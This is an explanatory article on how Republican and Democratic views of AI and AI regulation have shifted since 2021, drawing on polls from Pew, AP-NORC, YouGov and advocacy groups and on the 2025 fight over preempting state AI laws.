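# Partisan differences in American public opinion on AI regulation

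## How have Republican and Democratic views of AI changed since 2021?

The United States regulates how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence through laws, executive orders and agency rules. Congress has passed no general AI law, but some states have written their own, and presidents have set federal policy largely by executive order. Republicans tend to worry that regulation will slow business down and let officials make decisions that people could make for themselves, while Democrats tend to worry that unregulated companies will harm workers and consumers.

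In the early 2020s, Republicans were more anxious about AI than Democrats were. By 2026, Democrats were the more anxious party on most poll questions, although majorities of both parties thought AI was moving too fast. Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president from January 2021 to January 2025, and Donald Trump, a Republican, has been president since.

### How to read a party figure in a poll

Most of the evidence on voters comes from opinion polls, which report party figures in crosstabs, tables that break a poll's answers down by group. Pollsters ask people which party they identify with, and many then ask independents whether they lean towards one. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation in Washington, counts these leaners as partisans, as does AP-NORC (2026), the polling partnership of the Associated Press news agency and NORC, a research organisation at the University of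 Chicago. YouGov (2026), a commercial pollster, seems not to. It weights its sample to a population that is 31% Democratic and 33% Republican, which leaves more than a third of people in neither party. In AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, only 405 of the 2,140 adults (19%) fell outside the two parties. Party figures that include leaners cover more people with loose ties to the party.

Pollsters also differ in how they find people. Pew and AP-NORC use probability panels. Pew recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random, which gives nearly every adult a chance of selection (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). Many of the people invited to such panels don't take part, though. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) gives a cumulative response rate of 7.4% for a poll that month, because about a quarter of the households approached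 had joined the panel and about 30% of the members invited to the poll completed it. YouGov instead uses people who sign up to take paid surveys. It selects a sample of them that resembles the country in age, race, education and other traits, then adjusts for how they voted. This can work well, but the published margin of error assumes that the adjustment has removed any bias from using volunteers.

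The margin of error is the range within which chance alone would leave a poll's figure 95 times in 100. For a share p among n people, it is

margin = 1.96 × √( d × p × (1 − p) / n )

where d is the design effect. Pollsters count some respondents for more than others so that the sample matches the population, and this makes the results less stable, as if fewer people had answered. With no design effect (d = 1), 2,140 interviews would give a margin of 2.1 points at p = 50%. AP-NORC publishes 2.9, which implies a d of about 1.9, so the poll carries roughly as much information as a simple random sample of 1,100 people.

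Because n sits under the line, a party's margin is always wider than the whole poll's. AP-NORC's September sample had 1,066 Democrats (margin 4.3 points) and 669 Republicans (4.7), leaners included. Comparing the two means combining two uncertainties:

margin of the gap = √( 4.3² + 4.7² ) ≈ 6.4 points

In that poll 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said that AI was developing too quickly, as Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The party gap, which is the percentage of Democrats giving an answer minus the percentage of Republicans giving it, is therefore 22 points, give or take 6.4. The true figure plausibly lies anywhere from 16 to 28. It is not zero. (The published margins already include the design effect. Leaving it out would shrink the margin of the gap to under 5 points and make the poll look more exact than it is.)

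In Pew's June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about AI. The Ohio news site Mahoning Matters gives the poll's overall margin of error as 1.6 points. Even if the sample split into equal halves by party, the most favorable case, each half would have a margin √2 times the overall one. Comparing the halves multiplies it by √2 again, so the margin for the gap between the parties would be 3.2 points. The one-point gap is too small to show a difference. In any poll, a party gap smaller than twice the overall margin could easily be due to chance.

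### The concern series: two parties meeting from opposite sides

Pew has the longest series of comparable answers. Since 2021, it has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Anderson and Bishop report that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. The Republican share started higher and stayed higher for years, but fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in 2025.

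The national figure obscures nearly all of this change. It moved only from 52% in 2023 to 50% in 2025 because the two parties' shifts in opposite directions largely cancelled out. Those shifts brought the parties closer together, so Pew's results on this question show the opposite of polarisation over that period.

The 2021 results are not strictly comparable with later ones because Pew began the question that year with a short definition of AI, as computer programs that learn tasks such as recognising speech or pictures, and later dropped it. The overall results in Pew Research Center (2026) suggest that this mattered little, since the national figure was 37% with the old wording and 38% with the new wording a year later. The large increase came after that, from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023.

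Pew asked the question again in June 2026 and found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) breaks that result down by age but not by party, so the published results by party end with the 2025 tie. It is unclear whether Democrats have since become more concerned than Republicans.

### Who trusts the government to regulate AI

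Between 2024 and 2026, Democrats replaced Republicans as the party with less confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in 2024. When Pew surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026, the figures were 61% and 74%. The share had been 16 points higher among Republicans and was now 13 points higher among Democrats, a 29-point swing that is too large to be explained by sampling error.

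The table shows Pew's questions side by side, with figures from Anderson and Bishop and from Gottfried and colleagues. All figures are percentages, and each party includes people who lean toward it.

| Question | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More concerned than excited about AI | 2023 | 46 | 59 | −13 |
| More concerned than excited about AI | 2025 | 51 | 50 | +1 |
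| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI | 2024 | 54 | 70 | −16 |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI | 2026 | 74 | 61 | +13 |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59 | 60 | −1 |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 65 | 53 | +12 |
| Trust the US to regulate AI effectively | 2025 | 36 | 54 | −18 |
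| Trust the EU to regulate AI effectively | 2025 | 54 | about 33 | about +21 |

The last two rows come from a separate survey of 3,605 adults in March 2025, two months into Trump's second term. Democrats were more likely to trust the European Union than the United States to regulate AI, while Republicans were more likely to trust the United States. Most people in both parties distrusted China.

In 2024, Republicans and Democrats gave the same answer about AI companies. By 2026, Democrats had become more sceptical and Republicans less so, leaving a 12-point gap. As with the government results, the national total did not change, at 59% in both years.

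### Readings from 2026

Three polls in 2026 found that nearly the same share of Americans thought AI was advancing too fast: 63% in Pew's February survey, 63% in YouGov's July poll and 64% in AP-NORC's September poll. The gap between Democrats and Republicans varied more. In YouGov's poll, 68% of Democrats, 65% of independents and 56% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, a party gap of 12 points, compared with 22 points in AP-NORC's poll.

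Chance could account for all of the apparent near-doubling of the partisan gap over the summer. If YouGov's party groups matched its weighting targets, each had about 500 people, and its gap has a margin of error of about 8 points. AP-NORC's gap has a margin of 6.4 points. The two gaps differ by 10 points, and by the same arithmetic that difference has a margin of between 10 and 11 points. Differences in method could also have contributed. YouGov polled adult citizens from an opt-in panel, while AP-NORC polled all adults from a probability panel, and the two seem to treat people who lean toward a party differently.

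The same caution applies to a wider partisan gap from September. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. That 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is twice the July gap on the pace of AI, but the September question was different and more strongly worded. The sample may also differ, since The Economist/YouGov (2026) crosstab report for the September poll covers 1,401 registered voters, not adult citizens. Republicans seem more likely than Democrats to think AI is moving too fast without considering its risks very serious.

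Two more sources can show a trend because, in each, the same pollster asked the same question more than once. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares responses from 2023 and 2026 by ideology, which overlaps with party but is not identical to it. Concern about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%, so almost all of the current gap comes from the change among liberals.

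The other source, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers a shorter span. It reports results from a University of Pennsylvania probability panel that answered the same questions in February–March and June–July 2026. The share saying that government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans. The Republican rise is within sampling error for a group of about 500, and the gap between the parties (24 points, then 22) did not change meaningfully.

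### What might explain the changes

The change of president explains the confidence figures well. Pew asked about "the U.S. government", which meant Biden's administration in 2024 and Trump's in 2026. People who distrust a president have good reason to doubt the regulation his officials would produce, and Democrats lost confidence after their party lost the White House, while Republicans gained some. If this is right, the reversal is little evidence of how much regulation people want. The Annenberg results suggest that many Democrats favour strict rules on AI but have no faith in the present government to write them.

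Concern about AI is harder to explain this way. It rose 20 points among Democrats between 2021 and 2025, and 15 of those points came by 2023, while a Democrat was president. The fall among Republicans fits better because the presidency changed hands between the 2023 and 2025 surveys, but it is unclear from those two surveys whether concern fell before or after the election.

Changes in AI itself probably explain the early rise. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and national concern jumped in the following months. Concern must have risen among Republicans too, because if Democrats were at 31% in 2021 and the whole country at 37%, Republicans cannot have been anywhere near the 59% they reached two years later. Views of data centres, the large buildings full of computers that AI runs on, shifted in a similar way in 2026. Between Annenberg's two waves, opposition to building new ones nearby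 rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Both parties seem to react to new developments in AI in the same direction, which doesn't explain well why a gap would open between them unless they object to different things. To some extent they do. In the Annenberg survey, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to harm the environment.

Part of the apparent shift in party views may reflect changes within age groups. McClain and Park show that concern among adults under 30 rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while concern among those aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% in 2023 to 47%. Because young voters lean Democratic, a change among young people could look like a change among Democrats. Crosstabs by party alone or age alone cannot separate the two.

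The remaining explanation is party cues, the signals from a party's leaders that its voters use to form an opinion on an unfamiliar issue. AI has been a very unfamiliar one. *How new issues become polarized*, a study of legislators that combines a survey with case studies, finds broad early support in both parties for regulating AI, even in the more contentious ways. It attributes this support to AI still being a new issue, without established partisan cues or settled coalitions. On this account, the early agreement was real but would last only until party leaders signaled to their voters which side to take.

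The reputations of AI companies seem to reflect such cues. The Axios Harris Poll 100 scores well-known companies each year. According to The Washington Times (2026), OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, and gaps in the same direction had grown for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic, new to the ranking in 2026, had a gap of 1 point. Earlier that year, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The small gap for the one AI company in open conflict with a Republican president is suggestive, but it is a single case with no earlier score for comparison.

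Axios (2026) suggests that Trump's embrace of AI may be reassuring Republicans. In the same poll, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. But 35% of Democrats said the same, which is hard to reconcile with The Washington Times's remark that Democrats have almost no favourable view of AI companies. If Republicans are following Trump, they have not followed him very far, since more than half still say that AI is moving too fast and that government has done too little about it. In YouGov's series on AI and the end of humanity, conservatives' views did not change at all. Trump could still have influenced the results if liberals turned against AI because they associated it with him, but the numbers would look the same if liberals had become more worried about AI itself.

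Only an experiment can separate following party cues from weighing the arguments. In the classic design, described in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) varied the strength of the arguments for and against a policy, giving four combinations of strong and weak. They crossed these with three kinds of party information: none, a cue that the parties were not polarised on the issue, and a cue that they were. People are following the cue if their opinions match the party labels when the arguments are weak, and weighing the arguments if strong ones persuade them whatever the labels.

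Experiments of this kind on AI policy are hard to find. The closest is *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), a preregistered study that tested whether partisans discount bad news about their own side. Some respondents learned about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates, and others about deceptive uses by Republican candidates. One outcome was support for an immediate halt to developing powerful AI systems. However, the experiment linked the parties to misconduct with AI, not to positions on how to regulate it.

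In a poll, the advocacy group Demand Progress (2025) told 747 Democrats that Trump and some Republicans in Congress were the main people proposing a bill to stop states from regulating AI, and 70% said Democratic leaders should oppose the bill. The group did not ask anyone the same question without Trump's name, so the result cannot show how much of the opposition was due to his name. A survey could test this by describing one AI bill to a random sample, naming Trump as its sponsor for half of them, and comparing the answers within each party.

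## Which AI rules do voters of both parties support, and which divide them?

Majorities in both parties support most AI rules when pollsters describe them one at a time, and on many safety rules the gap between the parties is small enough that it could be due to chance. The parties disagree more when a question involves other countries, the environment or the armed forces.

### Support for regulation in general

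In early October, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less, according to *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Navigator Research, a polling project aligned with Democrats. Among Democrats, 74% wanted more regulation, compared with 61% of Republicans and 56% of independents. The gap between the parties was 13 points, but independents were less supportive than either party.

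The partisan gap was wider, at 22 points, when Annenberg asked in the summer whether government had done too little to regulate AI. The full answers, in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), help explain the gap. Few people in either party chose "too much" (8% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans), but Republicans, whose party holds the presidency, were much more likely to choose "about the right amount" (31%, against 12% of Democrats).

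In a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness in technology, the polling company Gallup asked whether government should prioritize maintaining rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or developing AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans chose to keep the rules. The wording probably increased support for the rules, because "maintain" implies that they already exist and data security is popular for reasons that have little to do with AI. Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind, so the result is weak evidence of support for new ones.

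Fox News found a similar balance in May 2026, when it asked 1,002 registered voters whether regulation should prioritize protecting the public interest or promoting innovation. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 83% of Democrats, 82% of independents and 77% of Republicans chose the public interest.

### Rules for the most powerful models

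The most detailed party figures on specific rules come from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that commissions polls. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 through Cint's opt-in web panels, and counted people who lean toward a party as independents. The table gives selected results from the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026). In a "choice", people picked between two approaches. "With arguments" means they read arguments for and against before answering.

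| Proposal | Format | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Party gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems | Agree or disagree | 88 | 83 | +5 |
| No AI smarter than humans until companies can demonstrate control | Agree or disagree | 84 | 83 | +1 |
| Mandatory safety and security standards, over no regulation | Choice | 82 | 77 | +5 |
| A bill in Congress requiring safety tests before release | With arguments | 72 | 72 | 0 |
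| A formal pre-release review that White House officials were considering | With arguments | 64 | 66 | −2 |
| Government tests for national security risks, as already under way | With arguments | 56 | 65 | −9 |
| Required government review, over voluntary review | Choice | 70 | 62 | +8 |
| Formal review like that for new drugs, over light-touch oversight | Choice | 76 | 64 | +12 |
| A basis in law for the federal office that tests AI models | With arguments | 67 | 66 | +1 |
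| Protection for AI company employees who report risks | With arguments | 68 | 70 | −2 |
| Export controls on AI software and hardware | With arguments | 61 | 72 | −11 |
| A temporary ban on more powerful systems, over no regulation | Choice | 73 | 56 | +17 |

Most of these gaps could be due to chance, because only those on drug-style review, export controls and the temporary ban are larger than their margins of error. AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) included 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans, and its published margin of 4.2 points for the whole sample implies a design effect of about 1.85. By the arithmetic used earlier for AP-NORC, a party gap then has a margin of about 10 points where opinion is evenly split and about 7 points where 85% agree. Although both parties are at 72% on mandatory testing, a true gap of up to 9 points either way would also fit the data.

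Six questions in the survey, five of them in the table, concern government testing or review of AI models before release. Republican support stays between 62% and 72%, while Democratic support ranges from 56% to 76%. Democratic support was low for testing that the Trump administration was already doing with AI companies and for a review that its officials were considering. It was higher for a bill in Congress, even though that question also included arguments against the proposal. Democrats seem to be responding to party cues, but the comparison can't isolate that effect because the bill would also have made testing compulsory, whereas the existing tests depended on agreements with companies.

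Republicans may care who does the testing. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) covers a May poll from Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, in which 71% of Republican voters preferred mandatory independent security testing and 17% preferred voluntary testing by companies. The 71% is 9 points higher than the share who chose required government review in the AI Policy Institute's survey. The public as a whole has a similar preference. In the Gallup survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems and 48% wanted the government to do it. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% of adults support independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment.

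But Republicans do support government tests in some settings. The University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults in July and August 2025 about AI that makes decisions in areas such as health care, hiring and criminal justice. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats would require such programs to pass a government test before use, and that 82% of Republicans and 78% of Democrats support government audits of programs already in use.

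The federal office in the table is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or bioweapons. It exists by executive action, so a president could abolish it, and about two-thirds of each party support establishing it in law. A new agency also seems popular. *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes strong bipartisan support for one among voters in political battlegrounds.

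Most Democrats and Republicans support rules against deceptive AI content in political advertisements, but they differ on how strict the rules should be. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March telephone poll of 1,397 adults that asked about AI-generated images and audio in these advertisements. Among Democrats, 45% favored a ban and 41% favored disclosure, compared with 32% and 51% of Republicans. Only 12% in each party wanted no federal regulation.

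### Other countries, the environment and the armed forces

The Fox News poll that found a 6-point gap between the parties on the public interest also found a much wider gap on international coordination. About 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries, while about 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act independently.

The Fox poll offered only two options, which may have exaggerated the split. Gallup asked how the country should develop AI technology and included a middle option, working with a small group of its closest allies. Democrats were nearly twice as likely as Republicans to prefer a broad coalition (58% to 30%), but only 19% of Republicans wanted the country to work alone. The comparison is loose because Gallup asked about developing AI, not regulating it. Still, many Republicans who chose independence in the Fox poll might accept working with a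 few close allies.

The gap also shrinks when the question names a specific danger. When the AI Policy Institute asked about shared safety standards for advanced AI and included the objection that China would carry on without restrictions, 55% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans supported the standards. In the Maryland survey, 77% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans favoured a treaty, enforced by an international agency, to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which can fire without human control. Respondents had first read the argument that such limits could give enemies an advantage.

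That result seems to conflict with opinion on military AI more generally. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 56% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats supported the military using AI to select targets, and 61% and 30% supported its use in surveillance for security purposes. Republicans may support military uses of AI as long as a person decides when to fire. They were also more likely than Democrats to support export controls, which restrict companies on national security grounds. Republicans seem more willing to accept limits on AI that would weaken an adversary than limits that might weaken the United States.

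Politico asked about China more directly in a September 2026 poll of over 2,000 adults. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes its finding that Americans are split on whether slowing down is acceptable if the country might fall behind, and that Trump's voters in particular prioritize keeping a lead. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) gives figures from the same poll by 2024 vote, which is close to party but not identical. Among those who voted for Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, 70% saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, as did 60% of Trump voters. Harris voters favored pausing development over continuing it for its potential benefits by 58% to 28%, and Trump voters did so by 44% to 40%.

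Trump voters disagree about whether AI safety should come before beating China, according to an earlier Politico poll covered in *Poll* (2026). Among those who identify with his MAGA ("Make America Great Again") movement, 42% favored making AI safe and 42% favored developing it as fast as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Among his other voters, 54% put safety first even if China develops AI faster.

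In September 2026, AP-NORC instead asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. Labow reports that similar shares of each party gave high importance to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. More Democrats than Republicans gave high importance to minimising environmental harm, while more Republicans did so for competing with other countries. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that Republicans also placed more weight on economic growth. The agreement on innovation suggests that Republicans are concerned less with technological progress for its own sake than with the country's prosperity and its position against rivals.

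### What a trade-off changes

The comparison below only partly supports the simplest explanation of these results, which is that party gaps are small when a rule comes without a drawback and widen when it comes with one.

| Question | Cost or rival goal in the wording | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Party gap | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More regulation of AI | None | 74 | 61 | +13 | Navigator Research |
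| Keep safety and data security rules | Slower development | 88 | 79 | +9 | Vigers and Lall |
| Put the public interest first | Promoting innovation | 83 | 77 | +6 | Balara |
| Pause AI development | Potential benefits | 58 (Harris voters) | 44 (Trump voters) | +14 | Landymore |
| Coordinate with other countries | Acting independently | about 60 | about 40 | about +20 | Balara |
| Ban autonomous weapons by treaty | Enemies could gain an advantage | 77 | 75 | +2 | Program for Public Consultation |

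Slower development alone does not divide the parties much. Navigator's question mentioned no trade-off but produced a wider gap than Gallup's, perhaps because many Republicans distrust the phrase "more regulation" whatever the subject. The AP-NORC gaps on the environment and foreign competition also appeared without a trade-off, since people could rate every goal as extremely important. A question's subject seems to affect the gap more than whether it includes a trade-off. Gaps tend to widen where AI touches a subject on which the parties already disagree, such as environmental protection, military power or how far to rely on other countries.

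Opinion on competition with China fits this account, but it depends heavily on how the question is worded. Balara (2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters, including majorities of every group, preferred careful development of AI over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. In June 2026, Narrative Strategies, a communications firm, asked 1,033 registered voters whether the country should move carefully to manage AI's risks or quickly to lead the world, and 73% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans chose care. MAGA voters split evenly on Politico's May question, which, unlike the other two, required people to accept that China would pull ahead if they chose caution. People who prefer speed may still care about safety, since those who see Chinese leadership in AI as a danger in itself may think a rule that allows it exchanges one safety risk for another.

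### Do advocacy polls exaggerate the agreement?

Groups campaigning for regulation produced much of the evidence on specific rules, and their questions encourage agreement. Some people tend to agree with any statement an interviewer puts to them, which survey researchers call acquiescence. The AI Policy Institute's highest figures, including the 86% of all voters who want an off switch, come from agree-or-disagree statements with no opposing case. One of these combined the claim that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI with a proposal that Congress address it, which makes disagreement awkward.

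The same survey shows how much a question's format can affect support. When respondents were asked whether companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can control it, 82% agreed. A similar but broader proposal, to ban systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, won 63% when the alternative was no regulation but only 21% when it was mandatory standards. The party gap was 1 point on the agree-or-disagree statement and 17 points on the choice between a ban and no regulation. The 82% result may therefore reflect a general wish for caution more than settled support for halting development.

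Sponsors also choose which results to emphasise. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) calls partisan differences negligible and lists the 11-point gap on export controls as the study's widest. The institute's topline results include wider gaps, among them 17 points on the ban and 12 points on drug-style review, but its chart of party differences omits both.

Pollsters with no stake in the outcome also find majorities in both parties. A Republican firm, Shaw & Company Research, helped to run the Fox News poll, in which 77% of Republicans put the public interest ahead of innovation. The Maryland researchers answered the complaint about one-sided wording most directly, by having experts from each side review the arguments. Majorities of 59% to 69% found the arguments against regulating decision-making AI convincing, yet more than 8 in 10 Republicans still favoured government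 tests. Doubts about who takes part remain, because that survey used opt-in panels, some from the same supplier as the AI Policy Institute's. Annenberg's use of a probability panel reduces those doubts, and most Republicans on it also wanted government to do more.

A September poll covered in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development. This adds some evidence of Republican support, even without a party breakdown. Even if Republicans were only 30% of the sample and made up all of the remaining 14%, just over half of them (16 of 30 points) would support the requirement. The true share is almost certainly higher, since the 14% must include some Democrats and independents.

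The Republican majorities for safety rules look real, but their size is uncertain. They are around 60% on broad questions from Annenberg and Navigator, compared with 77% to 83% on the AI Policy Institute's most popular items. Opinions may also be weakly held, because AI is not yet a leading issue for most voters. In October, Navigator found that 21% placed it among their top five priorities for the president and Congress, up from 7% in December 2025. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI ranked last of 13 issues in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. The poll was conducted for a group founded by Alex Bores, whose failed bid for Congress the AI industry had opposed.

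## Why are Republicans divided over AI regulation?

Most Republican voters support safety rules for AI, but the Republican president has spent most of his term trying to keep such rules few and voluntary. The populist right distrusts large technology companies and wants government to restrain them, while the tech right, made up of investors, executives and officials allied with the party, wants few limits on AI development. The two groups have fought hardest over preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides or blocks state laws on the same matter.

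### What each group wants

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, makes the populist case, describing AI as "against the working man, his liberty and his worth" and as a means of installing a rich and powerful elite (quoted in Toscano and Stone, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, warned in 2025 that blocking state laws could let Big Tech "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (MeriTalk). "Creators" are the musicians and other artists whose work AI can copy, while "conservatives" refers to an older complaint that technology companies suppress right-wing views. In a February 2024 Pew survey, most Republicans thought major technology companies were biased towards liberals (Benton Institute, *Americans' Views of Technology Companies*, 2024).

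Others hold the same position for different reasons. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* adds religious objections, fear of long-term catastrophe and anger over the visas that technology companies use to hire foreign workers. Republican governors also care about the right of states to make their own laws. Florida governor Ron DeSantis opposes Trump's efforts to override state AI laws and pushed unsuccessfully for a state AI "bill of rights". NBC News' *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts* describes how Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, was on the same side as Warren, a progressive Democratic senator, in November 2025.

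The tech right thinks building AI too slowly is the greater danger. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, calls developing it a "moral obligation" to children and to the future. David Sacks, an investor who served as Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, stresses national competition. He wants the United States to cut red tape, help its companies win and become "the easiest place to build" AI infrastructure. According to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from an advocacy institute, the tech right also believes that regulation helps China and protects established companies from new rivals, and that one federal law should replace the states' rules. On this argument, fifty sets of rules could put a small company out of business but would only inconvenience a large one with many lawyers.

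Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, also objects that Democratic states would end up writing the rules for everyone. He said left-wing groups wanted to use those states' regulations to "mandate woke AI", according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*. Companies rarely want to build a separate product for each state, so a strict law in California could affect what people in Texas can use.

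Both groups say they oppose concentrated corporate power, but they disagree about whether regulation reduces it. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that when the heads of leading AI companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, Trump's allies in Silicon Valley suspected a ploy to secure favourable rules. Sacks replied that the companies could slow themselves down, which answers the claim that they need Washington's permission but not the worry that a company slowing down alone would lose ground to its competitors.

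### The fight over state AI laws

Cruz floated a moratorium on state AI laws at a Senate hearing in May 2025. Trump's tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, would have blocked state regulation of AI for ten years in the version the House passed on 22 May. The laws at risk included a Utah ban on mental health chatbots advertising to their users, and laws against pornographic deepfakes in Republican and Democratic states, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025). The institute, a think tank that promotes marriage and family life, has opposed federal preemption of state AI laws.

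A budget bill of this kind needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but its provisions must concern federal money. The Senate therefore turned the ban into a condition on funding. The terms kept changing. In June the institute described terms that threatened states' broadband money as well as AI funds, while Insurance Journal (2025) describes a Senate version that would have withheld only a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Axios (2025) reports that Republican senators objected to the risk to internet grants and to losing AI laws that their states valued. According to PBS, a majority of Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote to Congress opposing the moratorium.

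Blackburn then negotiated a compromise with Cruz. It cut the moratorium to five years for states that wanted the federal AI money and exempted certain state laws as long as they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, 130 organisations warned in a letter that this condition could still block state laws on children's safety. Cruz would not remove the wording, and Blackburn abandoned the deal.

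She and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, offered an amendment to delete the moratorium. The Senate adopted it by 99 votes to 1, according to the committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The vote took place on 1 July, and only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep the moratorium. The rest of the bill passed the Senate by 51 to 50 and the House by 218 to 214, and Trump signed it on 4 July, according to Inside Privacy.

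Republicans were more divided than the 99–1 vote suggests. Even Cruz voted to delete the proposal after the compromise collapsed. Blackburn did not object to preemption in principle. She said Congress should first pass federal protections that override state law, such as the Kids Online Safety Act, and she later released her own national AI bill, which was meant, according to its full title, to eliminate "regulatory interstate chaos". She and Cruz could both accept a single national law, but Cruz was willing to block state laws before Congress had written one.

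Republican leaders revived preemption within months. In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, showed interest in adding it to the annual defence bill, and Trump urged Congress to pass it, the Daily Herald reported. That attempt failed too. In December Trump signed an executive order telling Sacks and the director of the White House science office to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework to Congress. A leaked draft of the order had also directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so a lasting override would still need Congress or the courts. Also in December, Chapin Fay, a Republican strategist, warned the party's congressional leaders against "tying ourselves to a historically unpopular tech industry", in a memo obtained by NOTUS.

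The White House had said it would leave states' child safety laws alone, according to the Institute for Family Studies. But in early 2026 it told Republican lawmakers in Utah that it opposed their bill requiring frontier AI companies to publish plans for reducing harm to children and the public. Politico's *Poll* reports that Doug Fiefia, the Republican who had introduced the bill, complained of an "unelected federal bureaucrat" discouraging states from acting. Fiefia was defending a regulation with language that conservatives often use against regulation.

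### What Republican voters say about preemption

More Republicans oppose preemption than support it in polls that ask about blocking state laws, but the margin depends on the wording. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* gives the highest figure. The group campaigns for children's safety online, and its question mentioned children. The Institute for Family Studies asked a plainer question with YouGov in June 2025, then asked about the defence bill in November, as its *Poll* describes. Demand Progress asked about a bill in Congress in December.

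| Sponsor and date | Sample | What the question described | Republican answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common Sense Media, May 2025 | 1,022 voters | A congressional ban on state AI laws, with a mention of children | 68% against |
| Institute for Family Studies, June 2025 | 763 people who voted in 2024 | Legislation to "block states from regulating A.I. for ten years" | Trump voters against by more than 20 points |
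| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | About 1,000 voters | Adding a block on state AI regulation to "a military spending bill" | Trump voters: 43% against, 25% for, 32% unsure |
| Demand Progress, December 2025 | Included 747 Democrats | A bill to stop states from passing their own AI laws | 47% against, 41% for |

The institute's November summary describes majorities against preemption across the parties, but only 43% of Trump voters opposed it, and nearly a third had no opinion. The result may also reflect some people's dislike of attaching unrelated measures to a defence bill.

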